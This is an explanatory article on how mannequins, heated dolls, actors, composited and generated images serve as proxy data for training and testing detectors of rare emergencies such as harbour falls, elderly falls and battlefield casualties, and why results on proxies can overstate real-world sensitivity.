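# Mannequins and simulated subjects as proxy data for rare emergencies, and how they differ from real cases

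## Why rare emergencies leave detectors with proxy data

Some automatic alarms have to recognise events that are rarely filmed, such as a person falling off a quay, a casualty lying hurt in rough country, or an old woman falling alone in her kitchen. Developers cannot gather enough recordings of these events, so they train and test the alarms on proxies, which are substitutes such as mannequins, actors and computer-generated images. A real case is the event itself, occurring in actual use. Much of what is known about how well these alarms work comes from proxies, and it is often unclear how much of it applies to real cases.

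Eight people had drowned in the fjord at the harbour front of Aalborg, Denmark, since 2008, according to *Detecting and Preventing Drowning Accidents using Thermal Cameras* (2016), a master's thesis from Aalborg University. The municipality wanted cameras that would detect future falls, and three thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, were installed at the harbour. The eight deaths happened before the cameras were installed, and would have given a dataset very few examples even if they had been filmed. Ordinary footage, by contrast, accumulates as long as the cameras run. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues released 298 hours of thermal video from the same harbour front, spread over eight months. Its successor, *LTDv2* (2025), has more than a million frames and almost 7 million annotations. The trade magazine GIT Sicherheit (2024) remarked that the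 harbour collection luckily holds few examples of abnormal behaviour, including falls.

Demand for such cameras has spread well beyond one Danish town. *Drownings are surging in Australia. AI can help*, published in The Conversation in January 2026, describes cameras along dangerous coastline with software that alerts emergency services within seconds when a wave washes a rock fisher into the sea.

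### From sensor to alarm

A detector here means the whole chain from sensor to alarm. In the Aalborg thesis, a program first locates each person in the thermal image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's position from noisy measurements, then follows that person from frame to frame. The program detects falls by combining a virtual trip-wire in the image with optical flow, a measure of how fast each patch of the image is moving. Newer detectors usually include a trained neural network between the sensor and the alarm.

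Most such chains end by comparing a number, the score, with a threshold. Wearable fall alarms are a simple example. One algorithm tested in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) combines the acceleration along three axes into a single magnitude and reports a fall when that magnitude exceeds 3.52 times gravity. Lowering the threshold lets the alarm detect softer falls, but also makes it go off more often when people drop heavily into armchairs.

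Two quantities describe how well this works:

- sensitivity = real cases that the detector finds ÷ all real cases
- false-alarm rate = alarms without a real case ÷ hours of operation (or opportunities)

Researchers often report specificity instead of the false-alarm rate. Specificity is the share of non-events for which the detector correctly raises no alarm, so it depends heavily on what counts as a non-event. Bagalà and colleagues divided 168 hours of recordings from seven people into 10,050 one-minute windows, and the algorithm with the best balance of results raised 39 false alarms. They excluded the windows in which the wearer was at rest, since no algorithm mistook those for falls. Specificity was about 97% on the remaining 1,170 windows, but would have been 99.6% with the resting windows included. Either way, the algorithm raised between five and six false alarms a day, which is the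 figure that matters to whoever answers the calls. According to Bagalà and colleagues, false alarms are the main reason monitoring services reject fall alarms.

Developers use training data to set a model's parameters or thresholds, and hold back test data to see how well the finished detector works on examples not used to build it. The Aalborg thesis divides 155 hours of night-time video this way, with 56 hours for training and for testing single modules, and 99 hours for an acceptance test of the whole system. Proxies can appear in the training data, the test data, or both.

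### Why the real cases are missing

The first reason is that real emergencies are rare. Falls among older people are about the most common emergency in this literature, since roughly 30% of people over 65 fall at least once a year. Yet Bagalà and colleagues estimate that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording, or about 300 years for one person wearing a sensor. With a ten-day battery, someone would have to fit and collect the sensor 10,000 times. Earlier studies support the estimate. One recorded four falls among fifteen high-risk patients in 18 days, and another recorded five in six months.

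Origo's *AI-alapú őr kerülhet az óceánjárókra* (2026), a Hungarian news article on a man-overboard alarm, reports that about 21 people a year go overboard among 30 million cruise passengers. At that rate, collecting 100 cases would take almost five years, even with working cameras on every cruise ship in the world. Most of the cases would be from late evening, when visibility is poor.

Causing a rare emergency on purpose would produce real data, but it is dangerous. Even a mild imitation carries risk, and the necessary precautions change what the sensor records. Nikolov, Liu and Moeslund (2022) report in *Imitating Emergencies* that volunteers who jumped into the harbour at Aalborg had to leap well clear of the wall for safety, whereas someone who stumbles off a quay may fall close beside it. Developers of wearable alarms have their volunteers fall onto mattresses and crash mats.

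Ethics and privacy also limit the supply of real footage. Nobody may let a person drown to record it, and an observer who sees the accident in time has a duty to intervene. Footage that does exist may show an identifiable person in extreme distress. Madan, Siemon and colleagues (2023) write in *ThermalSynth* that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has made it hard to acquire personal images on a large scale. Thermal cameras reduce the privacy problem because they do not pick up facial detail. This helped the Aalborg researchers publish hundreds of hours of footage of ordinary harbour activity, but it did not give them recordings of falls.

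### Four families of proxy

The substitutes that developers have come up with fall into four families.

- Physical objects. Mannequins are the main example: human-shaped objects that stand in for a person. The Aalborg group threw a clothed rubber doll, warmed with hot water, into the harbour.
- People acting. For *TaFall* (2026), a fall detector that uses low-detail heat sensors, 35 volunteers performed 3,005 falls. They were aged 20 to 39, though older people are the ones for whom a fall most often turns into an emergency. *MOBDrone* (2022) is a set of drone videos of people in the water who pretended to need rescue.
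- Synthetic data, which a computer renders, composites or generates. Madan and colleagues placed computer-animated figures in thermal images of the harbour and had them fall in.
- Real data borrowed from another setting. The real falls that Bagalà and colleagues used came almost entirely from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a disease related to Parkinson's that affects about 5 people in 100,000 and makes them fall often. As records of falling they are genuine. As evidence about older people in general they are a proxy, and Bagalà and colleagues name this as their study's main limitation, while thinking that the conclusions may still generalise.

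The term "staged event" covers emergencies that people act out or perform with a mannequin, which includes most work with actors and much of the work with objects.

A single study may combine several kinds of proxy data. For *Search and Rescue Image Dataset for Person Detection*, Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos filmed actors playing exhausted and injured people in quarries, grass and forest shade. They took 1,981 images from about 35 minutes of drone footage, then made an extended version with simulated fog, snow and ice. *ThermalSynth* mixes more sources, placing computer-modelled figures on real harbour video and animating them with motion capture from live performers. Madan and colleagues then tested the resulting detectors on volunteers' jumps and a rubber doll, so neither the training nor the testing used an accidental fall.

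The field's terminology can obscure its use of proxy data. Madan and colleagues label the volunteers' jumps "real" and the doll footage "semi-real", and their abstract refers to "actual falls". In the volunteer footage, the camera and the person are real, but the emergency is staged. A sensitivity of 100% on "real" data in this literature can easily mean that the system detected every jump by people who had been asked to jump.

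### Training, comparing, certifying

A proxy may be good enough for one purpose but unfit for another, and much of the imprecise discussion about whether proxies "work" comes from not distinguishing between purposes.

A proxy used for training has to lead the model to features that real cases share, but it can be wrong in many other ways. The figures in *ThermalSynth* have the same texture from head to toe, while the texture of people in real thermal footage varies with their clothes and bags. Networks trained on these figures still detected nearly all of the volunteers' jumps. Training mistakes can also be corrected in principle, because a test on different material can expose them.

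Scores used to compare two detectors can be too high or too low, as long as the better detector scores higher. Proxy data may not meet even this requirement, because different proxies can rank the same detectors differently. Madan and colleagues trained two standard image-classifying networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on the same synthetic falls. On the volunteers' jumps, AlexNet had a sensitivity of 100% and ResNet-18 had 94%, but on the doll, AlexNet had 41% and ResNet-18 had 57%. A developer would therefore choose a different network depending on which test they used. The jump result is weak evidence, since that test contained 18 fall samples of three frames each and the networks differed by only one sample. The doll test was larger, but its size is unclear because Madan and colleagues report it as 580 fall frames in one place and as 41 falls in another.

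Proxy data must meet the highest standard when it is used to certify a detector, because the detection rate itself has to be accurate. A ship's operator or a city wants to know what share of real accidents the system will catch. ZOE, the man-overboard alarm in the Origo report, monitors the water around a ship with 12 to 26 optical and thermal cameras. Its British maker, Zelim, ran it on the cruise ship Ambition for 90 days of winter weather, and it now has a certificate of compliance with international safety standards. Zelim also claims a rescue rate of nearly 100% in tests. At 21 accidents a year, about five passengers would have gone overboard from all the world's cruise ships in those 90 days, so it is very unlikely that any fell from the Ambition. A success rate from tests like these almost certainly comes from staged events. That may be sound evidence, but its value depends on how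 closely the staged falls resembled real accidents, which the success rate alone does not show.

### What real footage can measure

A long trial at sea supplies ninety days of real spray, gulls, darkness and passengers leaning on railings. Developers of other emergency detectors also have plenty of ordinary scenes on which to count false alarms, but they have so few real emergencies that they can usually measure sensitivity only on proxies.

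Bagalà and colleagues describe a trial of an early fall alarm built into a vest. Two teams of five elderly volunteers wore it for a total of 833 hours, and it raised 42 false alarms, about one every twenty hours. Nobody fell, so the trial gave a usable real-life false-alarm rate but could not measure sensitivity, the share of falls that the alarm detects.

Published results tend to list detection rates and false alarm rates side by side, as though both came from the same kind of data. The abstract of the Aalborg thesis reports that the system detected 100% of all falls and raised only 0.08 false alarms an hour, or roughly one every twelve and a half hours. The false alarms come from real nights at the harbour, but the falls were almost certainly jumps by volunteers, since Madan and colleagues describe the fall footage recorded there in 2016 that way.

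A false-alarm figure can be unreliable even when it comes from real footage. The Aalborg recordings covered night hours only. The test sets in *ThermalSynth* contained no birds landing on the water, no passing boats and no one throwing things in, so Madan and colleagues treat their high specificity as an ideal case. Season also matters. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov and colleagues trained models on February footage and found that most did worse as the test months moved further from winter. Leaving the camera running for a year would fill these gaps, because it would record birds, boats and warm evenings at little cost and with no harm to anyone.

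The imbalance also affects how developers set the threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms, which developers can confirm on real video within days. It also makes the detector miss more emergencies, but developers can measure that only on proxies, which may be easier to detect than the accidents they replace. A developer under pressure from annoyed operators therefore has much stronger evidence that a higher threshold reduces false alarms than of how many more emergencies it would miss.

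A detector's sensitivity to real cases can be measured only by waiting long enough for them to occur or by finding people who have the emergency often. Bagalà and colleagues tested thirteen published algorithms on 29 usable real falls. On average, the algorithms detected 57% of them, although several had scored close to 100% on staged falls.

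## What mannequins and actors reproduce and what they leave out

A proxy's value depends on which kinds of signal, or channels, the detector uses. An unheated mannequin in a winter coat looks like a person in ordinary camera footage but may hardly stand out from the pavement in a thermal image.

### Six channels

Most detectors for casualties and falls use one or more of these:

| Channel | Real casualty | Mannequin | Healthy actor | Detectors affected |
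|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shape and skin | Human outline, often crumpled or half hidden; wounds, blood, pallor | Human outline, stiff joints, uniform skin, painted wounds | Real body, healthy colour, painted wounds | Person detectors, injury classifiers, camera-based pulse meters |
| Heat | Steady body heat, which fades after death | None, unless someone warms it | Steady body heat | Thermal cameras |
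| Movement | Stumbling, flailing, collapse, twitching or stillness | Only what a push or throw gives it | Deliberate and careful | Fall alarms, motion trackers |
| Breathing and pulse | Fast, weak, irregular or absent | Absent, unless a motor imitates them | Normal pulse; breathing partly under the actor's control | Chest-motion and pulse meters |
| Radar return | Reflection from wet tissue, with chest movement | Varies with the material; no chest movement | Same as any living body | Vital-sign radar |
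| Sound | Cries, gasps, confused speech or silence | Silence, unless it has a loudspeaker | Performed | Microphones, speech analysis |

The outline is the easiest part of a person to copy. Al-Naji, Perera and colleagues (2019), in *Life Signs Detector Using a Drone in Disaster Zones*, filmed a clothed mannequin in a wig from the air. OpenPose, a program that locates a body's joints in an image, detected the mannequin's torso, as it did the torsos of living volunteers. People could tell from about eight metres away that the mannequin was not human.

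Injuries are harder to reproduce. Developers imitate them with moulage, which is make-up and props on an actor or mannequin. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US defence research contest in assessing casualties remotely. The team collected images of about 500 victims in moulage to train its later models, then compared three methods on yes-or-no questions about injuries. For severe bleeding, accuracy ranged from 44% to 51%, about the same as guessing, while the best method reached 84% for head injuries. It is hard to tell whether the models or the moulage caused the poor result on bleeding. Real blood can also collect out of sight. In Tech Briefs' video *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, one speaker points out that medics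 often roll a patient over to check the back for blood, which the robots do not do.

Each heartbeat also slightly changes the colour of the skin, and remote photoplethysmography measures heart rate from that change in ordinary video. Unlike a mannequin, an actor provides this signal. Hughes and colleagues found that the technique often failed when the robot had no clear view of skin, which is likely when dust, blood or clothing covers a casualty.

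Their robots also used a thermal camera to measure breathing from the temperature of the air around the nose and mouth. The measurements agreed with a chest-worn sensor about 90% of the time when the breath and face were at least 5 °F (about 3 °C) warmer or cooler than the surroundings. A living actor meets that condition on a cool day, but an ordinary mannequin has no breath to measure, even if its surface is warm.

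Staged movement is often more controlled than movement in a real emergency. Hughes and colleagues tried an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. It measured breathing to within four breaths a minute when people kept still, but often failed if they moved even slightly. Movement also hid the pulse in their radar signal, so they had the robot ask victims through a loudspeaker to stay still. An actor can do this, but someone in severe pain or having a seizure may not be able to.

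Radar tracks chest movement by measuring tiny changes in distance. *Victim Detection and Localization in Emergencies* lists low-power microwave radar as a way to find heartbeat and breathing under rubble, at a range of a few metres. A mannequin with a rigid chest cannot be used to test whether radar detects these movements. The target's material also affects how much of the beam comes back, and Hughes and colleagues used the strength of the return to check whether their radar was pointing at a person. Wet tissue reflects microwaves strongly, while a thin rubber or plastic shell should let much of the beam through, so a radar may miss a mannequin that a camera detects easily.

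Drones can also carry microphones to pick up distress calls. Actors can shout, gasp and give muddled answers to questions, and the contest rules from DARPA (2026) list gasping, snoring and wheezing among the signs of respiratory distress, which actors can imitate. A model trained on these performances may learn what people think distress sounds like. The training data should also include casualties who make no sound.

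### A warm doll in Aalborg harbour

The Aalborg doll was meant to reproduce human heat and movement at low cost. Nikolov and colleagues started with an inflatable rubber doll that was 1.6 m tall and weighed only 1.5 kg. They dressed it in a tracksuit, hooded sweatshirt, gloves, socks and a winter hat, strapped a 2 kg training weight to each limb, and braced its legs with aluminium tubes. This brought its weight to 9.5 kg. Electric heating pads would not have lasted in seawater, so the team poured hot water from thermos flasks over the clothes before each fall.

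In a laboratory, researchers compared the doll's temperature with that of 11 volunteers at the head, the torso, each arm and each leg. The doll had warmer legs and a cooler head than the people, but the researchers judged its overall temperature to be close to human. Their camera recorded only relative brightness, so they converted each image to degrees using a single thermometer reading from the middle of the body. The torso temperatures are therefore fairly dependable, but those of the head and limbs are less certain.

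The doll then cooled by 0.12 °C a second outdoors at 0 °C, 0.06 °C a second outdoors at 17 °C, and 0.03 °C a second indoors at 24 °C. Nikolov and colleagues required it to be at least 5 °C warmer than the background, and concluded that they would have at least three to four minutes to perform a fall before it needed more hot water. That margin only ensures that the camera can distinguish the doll from the background. The doll resembles a person for a shorter time, because a living person keeps producing heat, while the doll would lose more than 20 °C in three minutes at 0.12 °C a second.

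The researchers filmed 22 doll falls at the harbour, pushing, throwing or kicking the doll in for some and letting it topple by itself for others. They compared the doll's movement with that of volunteers in five older videos, using optical flow to measure the fastest movement at the harbour edge in each frame. The peaks were fairly similar, at 10.48 pixels per frame for the doll and 12.54 for the volunteers.

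The doll's falls differed more from the volunteers' over the full course of the movement. Nikolov and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which measures the difference between two signals after stretching them to line up. The doll's falls were on average 60.16 away from the mean volunteer fall, while the volunteers' own falls were 33.84 away from it. This comparison favors the volunteers, because each of them contributed a fifth of the mean. With an ordinary distance, comparing each volunteer with the mean of the other four would raise 33.84 by a quarter, to about 42. Time warping complicates the correction, but the doll would probably still be well outside the volunteers' range. Nikolov and colleagues attribute the difference to the doll's low weight and to the volunteers jumping well clear of the wall.

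### Can the doll replace people?

Nikolov and colleagues conclude that footage of the doll can substitute for footage of people. Their main evidence is a test of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, which they trained on pedestrians from the same harbour and then ran on both sets of falls. Its average confidence score was 0.730 for the doll and 0.761 for the volunteers, a difference of 4%.

That average covers only the frames in which YOLOv5 detected the doll or volunteer, so a miss does not lower it. YOLOv5 detected the doll in 62.1% of frames and the volunteers in 77.7%. If missed frames count as zero, the scores fall to roughly 0.45 for the doll and 0.59 for the volunteers, and the difference grows from 4% to 23%. Nikolov and colleagues attribute the doll's lower detection rate partly to people and objects hiding it before it fell. This is puzzling, since they also say they kept only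 the frames between the harbour edge and the water.

YOLOv5 did not detect the doll at all in 3 of the 22 doll videos. In one, the doll was not warm enough. In the other two, it was closer to horizontal in the camera's view. Those two misses may be due more to the detector than to the doll, because a person who trips may also go over the edge horizontally. The five volunteers jumped on purpose, so they may never have been in that posture. Five videos are also too few to compare miss rates, since a detector that misses 3 falls in 22 would detect all five almost half the time.

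The volunteers are also a proxy, so a doll that resembles them may not resemble a person falling by accident. In some ways the doll may imitate an accident better than the volunteers do, because Nikolov and colleagues pushed it in close to the wall, where someone who stumbles might fall, and it made no attempt to land safely. But its limbs hardly moved in the air, which made its outline less human just before it reached the water. On average, YOLOv5 lost track of the doll two frames before impact and of the volunteers one frame before.

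Nikolov and colleagues compared the doll with the volunteers only up to the splash. They left out later frames because the volunteers were mostly under water and swam out of view, while the doll quickly lost its heat. Their results therefore don't help a developer whose alarm must detect signs of a person in the water before calling for rescue. An air-filled doll should also float much higher than a person.

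Detecting a person in mid-air is also easier than recognising a fall. The two *ThermalSynth* networks, which had to recognise falls, did far worse on the doll than on the volunteers' jumps. This suggests that the two kinds of footage are not interchangeable.

Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that their doll, at 9.5 kg, is far lighter than a normal person, that this made the fall footage less accurate, and that the doll cannot hold a steady temperature for long. They propose adding a weighted vest to bring it up to 25 kg, 3D-printed joints, and heating pads with a temperature sensor. They also recommend the doll for the initial stages of building a fall detector. The evidence supports that use much better than it supports using the doll as a substitute for people.

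### Signals that no longer change together

A real casualty's signals often have a common cause. Someone who is losing a lot of blood usually becomes pale and cool, and their heartbeat and breathing speed up. A healthy actor with a painted haemorrhage still has a normal pulse. Each signal may be realistic when a developer checks it separately, but the signals don't change together as they usually do in a real casualty.

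In DARPA's Triage Challenge, the actors wear heart and breathing sensors of the kind that runners and cyclists use, as Tech Briefs reports, and the organisers compare the robots' readings with those from the sensors. DARPA accepts a heart rate within five beats a minute of the true value. It defines severe haemorrhage entirely by visible blood, which must be oozing, squirting or pooling, or present on at least four regions of the body. The same actor can therefore be correctly described as having both "life-threatening bleeding" and a pulse of "70 beats a minute". A robot that reported no severe haemorrhage because the pulse was normal would lose points, although a doctor might doubt the bleeding for the same reason.

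Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people with severe bleeding have a pulse above 120, compared with 5% of other casualties. A pulse above 120 then multiplies the odds of severe bleeding by 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05). Among actors, a fast pulse is equally common with and without painted blood, so the multiplier is 1, and a model trained on them would learn to give pulse no weight. In real use, it could then miss severe bleeding in a casualty who has a fast pulse but whose coat hides the blood.

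Mannequins can introduce false correlations into the data. If a team uses mannequins for all its simulated amputations, because a missing leg is easier to show on a mannequin than on a living actor, every amputee in the data will have no pulse. A model that combines images with vital signs might then learn to predict death from a missing leg.

Healthy actors can also hide a faulty measurement, because their pulses cover a narrow range. In the first year of the contest, Hughes and colleagues used a neural network called MTTS-CAN to read heart rates from video, and its results often looked reasonable. Further analysis suggested that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats a minute, whatever the true rate. An estimate in that range is within three beats of an actor's pulse of 75, so it would count as correct under DARPA's rules. For a bleeding casualty with a pulse of 130, it would be more than 50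 beats too low and would make a dangerous condition look normal.

Actors could exercise before lying down, which would widen the range of pulses and expose this kind of guessing. But a fast pulse would be linked with blood only if the organisers chose the "bleeding" actors to exercise, and even then their skin would be flushed and warm when it should be pale and cool. Recordings of real patients' vital signs include their pulses but seldom come with matching pictures.

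### Mannequins as people without vital signs

A mannequin has no breath or pulse, so it is a poor stand-in for a living casualty. For the same reason, some researchers use one to represent the dead. It then serves as a negative example, a case in which the detector should find nothing.

The drone study by Al-Naji and colleagues is the clearest case. Eight volunteers aged 20 to 40 lay on the ground in four poses each, breathing normally, while a drone filmed them from four to eight metres away. A 1.96 m mannequin stood in for a dead person. The program located the upper torso, averaged the brightness of its pixels in every frame, smoothed the signal, and counted the peaks over 30 seconds, which occur regularly when a chest rises and falls. It counted between 7 and 13 peaks for the volunteers and none or one for the mannequin. Al-Naji and colleagues report 100% accuracy.

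They did not use real bodies because research on the dead requires a high perceived benefit to society, and they thought such research might suit a more mature product. This was reasonable at such an early stage, but it left them with one mannequin in four poses as the only negative example. Even if those four results were independent, they would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 50%.

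Unlike a mannequin, a person who has just died is still warm, has real skin and soft tissue, and lies limp. Most of these differences are irrelevant for a program that only counts chest movements, so the mannequin is a fair negative example. But a thermal camera could separate a cold mannequin from warm volunteers without measuring any breathing, and would then have trouble with a body that had not yet cooled.

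The larger weakness is in the choice of living subjects. The volunteers' 7 to 13 peaks in 30 seconds correspond to 14 to 26 breaths a minute, which is ordinary breathing. Someone close to death who gasps four times a minute would produce about two peaks, much closer to the mannequin's count than to any volunteer's. The study therefore compared a mannequin with people breathing normally and left out the people for whom the distinction matters most. The University of South Australia's announcement, *World first study with drone cameras able to identify survivors*, described the system as ideal for situations including earthquakes, mass shootings and combat search and rescue. It called for more testing in bad weather and with partly hidden bodies, but those tests could still leave out anyone who was barely breathing.

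A follow-up, *Detection and Localisation of Life Signs from the Air* (Perera, Khanam and colleagues, 2020), tested a program that detects breathing without looking for a human shape. The program divides the video into 78 overlapping tiles, amplifies movements at breathing frequencies, and marks the tiles that seem to contain a breathing chest. It could find people under a camouflage net, although these were again healthy volunteers pretending to sleep. Three of the ten aerial videos included a mannequin as well as a living person, and in all three the program marked only the living person. The false detections came from two videos of people lying face down. In the worse one, fewer than half of the marked tiles were correct, possibly because the drone's rotors were blowing the grass. A detector that responds only to movement can reject a motionless mannequin about as easily as a rock. Swaying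 grass is a much harder negative example, and a dead person's jacket flapping in the wind may be too.

A trained model may find other ways to tell mannequins from people, such as plastic skin when every "dead" example is a mannequin. Researchers call a feature a "shortcut" if it separates the classes in the proxy data but not in real cases. Hughes and colleagues deliberately built a check for mannequins into their system. Because the contest included both actors and mannequins, they used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to decide whether a victim was a mannequin. The answer affected how the system interpreted vital signs, since an ordinary mannequin should have a heart rate of zero. This rule is sensible in the contest, but a real disaster has no mannequins, so there it could only do harm, for example if the model mistook a pale, motionless survivor for a mannequin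 and the system then discounted a faint pulse.

Living people can provide the negative examples instead. In *Real-time breath recognition by movies from a small drone* (Saitoh, Takahashi and colleagues, 2021), 46 medical workers lay on their backs and drew notes that told them either to breathe or not to breathe. A small drone landed on each person's abdomen and then hovered above. Because the same person appears in both conditions, a detector can't tell them apart by skin, clothing, body shape or warmth, and has to rely on breathing or on some side effect of holding one's breath. The design can't test a pulse detector, because the volunteers' hearts keep beating. It also leaves out very weak breathing, which is hard to see from the air. In *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones*, a survey of international experts, some said that signs of life such as breathing movements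 are difficult to detect in drone images, and the experts strongly agreed that anyone whom a drone operator classes as lacking signs of life needs a second assessment on the ground.

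## Training detectors on rendered, generated and borrowed data

A University of Pennsylvania team building triage robots for the DARPA contest typically got 8 to 16 usable photographs from about four hours of staging injuries with mannequins and make-up. According to *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), image generators gave the team at least 2,000 pictures per class in under 48 hours on a single graphics processor. Neural networks usually need thousands of examples, which helps explain why developers add computer-made images.

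Researchers create substitute training data mainly by rendering scenes in a simulator, pasting people into photographs of disasters, generating new pictures with a diffusion model, or altering healthy people's vital signs to resemble a patient's. Any of these methods can produce many examples, but it is much less certain that they reproduce the variation among real casualties.

### Rendered scenes

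A simulator can produce any number of labelled scenes, but a model trained on them may learn the simulator's quirks. Developers usually address this with domain randomisation. They vary bodies, lighting, textures and sensor faults at random, often more widely than is realistic, in the hope that real scenes will fall within the range. Military researchers train on synthetic radar images of vehicles for similar reasons.

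An early version for casualties came from Saputra, Rakicevic and Kormushev (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Learning for Casualty Detection from Ground Projected Point Cloud Data*. Their rescue robot had to find a person lying on the floor with a depth camera, which produces a point cloud, a set of points marking the surfaces in view. They worked as follows:

1. They made 216 computer models of bodies by combining six heights, three values of body mass index, three ratios of sitting height to stature, and four ages.
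2. They placed the bodies in a simulator in various positions and orientations. A virtual depth camera recorded 10,000 point clouds with a body and 10,000 without.
3. A program projected each cloud onto the floor to make a height map, and cut out the objects that stood out from it.
4. A small neural network learned to sort the cut-outs into casualties and other things.

The network was 99.6% accurate on new synthetic point clouds but only 83.2% accurate on those from the real robot's camera. Saputra and colleagues then damaged the synthetic data in several ways and retrained the network each time. Deleting random patches of points raised accuracy on real data to 91.1%, probably because real depth cameras also return no data from badly lit or poorly reflecting surfaces. Adding Gaussian noise, a standard kind of random speckle, to the finished height maps lowered accuracy on real data to 77.8%.

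The detector trained with the best mixture of missing patches, sensor noise and thinned-out points reached 95% on 200 real samples. Saputra and colleagues chose that mixture by its score on 600 other real samples, so real data influenced the detector even though the network never trained on any. Their settings cover the body's size, age and direction but not the position of its limbs, so someone curled up on the floor may not resemble anything in the training data.

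The wrong kind of variation can also make a detector worse. For research on finding missing persons in forests, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) released *ForestPersons*, a set of 96,482 images of volunteers standing, sitting and lying under trees, filmed with handheld and tripod cameras at the height where a small drone would fly. Adding motion blur and noise to every training image, to imitate a drone's camera, cut the detector's average precision on real drone footage from 61.4 to 35.8 out of 100. (Average precision combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) Most of the drone's frames were sharp. Random faults help when the real sensor has them too, so developers need to check for them in real sensor data.

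### People pasted into disasters

Compositing starts from a real photograph of a disaster and adds the victims. *UAV-Enhanced Combination to Application* (Nihal, Yen and colleagues, 2024) took its backgrounds from 1,345 aerial images of fires, floods, collapsed buildings and traffic accidents. A program cut people out of a separate collection of photographs, discarded very small cut-outs, resized the rest at random, and put them in random places on the backgrounds. Because the program sets each person's position, it can label them without human help. The dataset, C2A, has 10,215 images and more than 360,000 people.

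The people and the rubble are both real, but they were not in the same scene. A pasted person casts no shadow on the ground and may be lit from the wrong side or float above a flood. Nihal and colleagues acknowledge the unrealistic sizes and positions, though they suggest that these may also make models more robust. They wanted the dataset to include people partly hidden by debris, but their published algorithm places each person on top of the background, so the rubble can never cover them.

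A detector trained on C2A scored 78.4 out of 100 on C2A's own test images, but 25.9 on the staged rescue photographs by Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos. A detector trained on general, disaster-free pictures of people scored 34.7 on the same photographs. Training on both C2A and the general pictures raised the score to 66. C2A's composites were therefore worse training data than ordinary photographs when used alone, but very useful when added to them.

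It is unclear why training on C2A alone worked so badly. The detector may have learned to find the edges of cut-outs, which would help only on C2A's test images. The change of scene could also explain it, because the rescue photographs show quarries and grass instead of disasters, and usually far fewer people. Nihal and colleagues call the rescue photographs "real-world" images, although the injured people in them are actors.

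### Generated wounds

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text description. It can also start from a real photograph with some noise added and produce a variation on that photograph. Developers can fine-tune the model on their own images, which should help it draw things that are rare in its original training data.

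Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps a classifier recognise injuries. They began with 566 photographs from disaster simulations and their own sessions, and removed those that were unclear or of poor quality. This left 362 images of 211 subjects, some photographed from up to four angles. The classifier had five tasks. For severe bleeding, head injuries and torso injuries, it had to decide whether the injury was present. For the arms and the legs, it had to decide whether there was a wound, an amputation or neither.

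For each task, the researchers put 70% of the subjects in the training set and 30% in the validation set, so that nobody appeared in both. They then tried several methods separately, using each to enlarge the training set to 2,000 images per class. The main baseline was AugMix, which distorts a photograph in several random ways and blends the results, without using a generator. They measured performance by macro-recall, which is recall (the machine-learning term for sensitivity) averaged over the classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50% with two classes and 33.3% with three.

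The generators differed in how closely they kept to the photographs. StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, learned directly from them. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and used DreamBooth, a method of fine-tuning such models to link a new word to the injury. Img2Img makes variations on single photographs, while IP-Adapter uses a photograph instead of text as its prompt. OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 generated images from 2,000 written prompts, without the photographs.

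The table gives macro-recall on the arm task for a classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image model that the researchers left unchanged. The other columns give results on all five tasks for ResNet50, a network they trained end to end.

| Training images | Arms, DINOv2 (%) | Bleeding, ResNet50 | Head, ResNet50 | Torso, ResNet50 | Arms, ResNet50 | Legs, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
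| Original photographs only | 33.3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Duplicated photographs | 39.4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| AugMix | 37.8 | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| StyleGAN2 | 27.4 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 44.1 | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 |
| DreamBooth | 42.1 | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| Img2Img | 40.3 | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 |
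| DreamBooth with Img2Img | 41.1 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| IP-Adapter | 42.9 | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | 40.6 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 |

*ResNet50 columns: change in macro-recall from AugMix, in percentage points.*

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no generator consistently beat AugMix. On the arm task, six of the seven generative methods did better than AugMix with DINOv2, but all seven did worse with ResNet50. With pictures from gpt-image-1.5, the DINOv2 classifier scored 82.5% on severe bleeding but only 47.0% on torso injuries, which is below chance. With ResNet50, the same generator was 15.2 points behind AugMix on bleeding.

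DreamBooth combined with Img2Img looks better than that conclusion suggests, at least with ResNet50, where it gained on four tasks and lost less than a point on the fifth. But the validation sets are too small to support a firm conclusion. They contain about 63 subjects each, and if ten of those had an amputation, classifying one of them differently would change the recall for amputations by ten points. Zhang and colleagues' standard errors don't include this uncertainty, because they regenerated the images but kept the same validation subjects.

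More synthetic data didn't reliably help either. With gpt-image-1.5, average macro-recall over the five tasks was 59.3% with two synthetic images for each real one, and 51.2% with ten. The problem also extended beyond injuries and very small datasets. When the researchers repeated the experiment on photographs of welds, starting with 500 real images per class, AugMix reached 80.5% and the five generative methods reached between 75.4% and 77.8%.

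### Realistic but too easy

Some of the generated pictures showed impossible anatomy or injuries that didn't match the label. Zhang and colleagues were more concerned about the pictures that looked right. They picked about 50 good examples from each of five methods and used them to test classifiers trained on AugMix images. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on these synthetic examples than on matched real ones.

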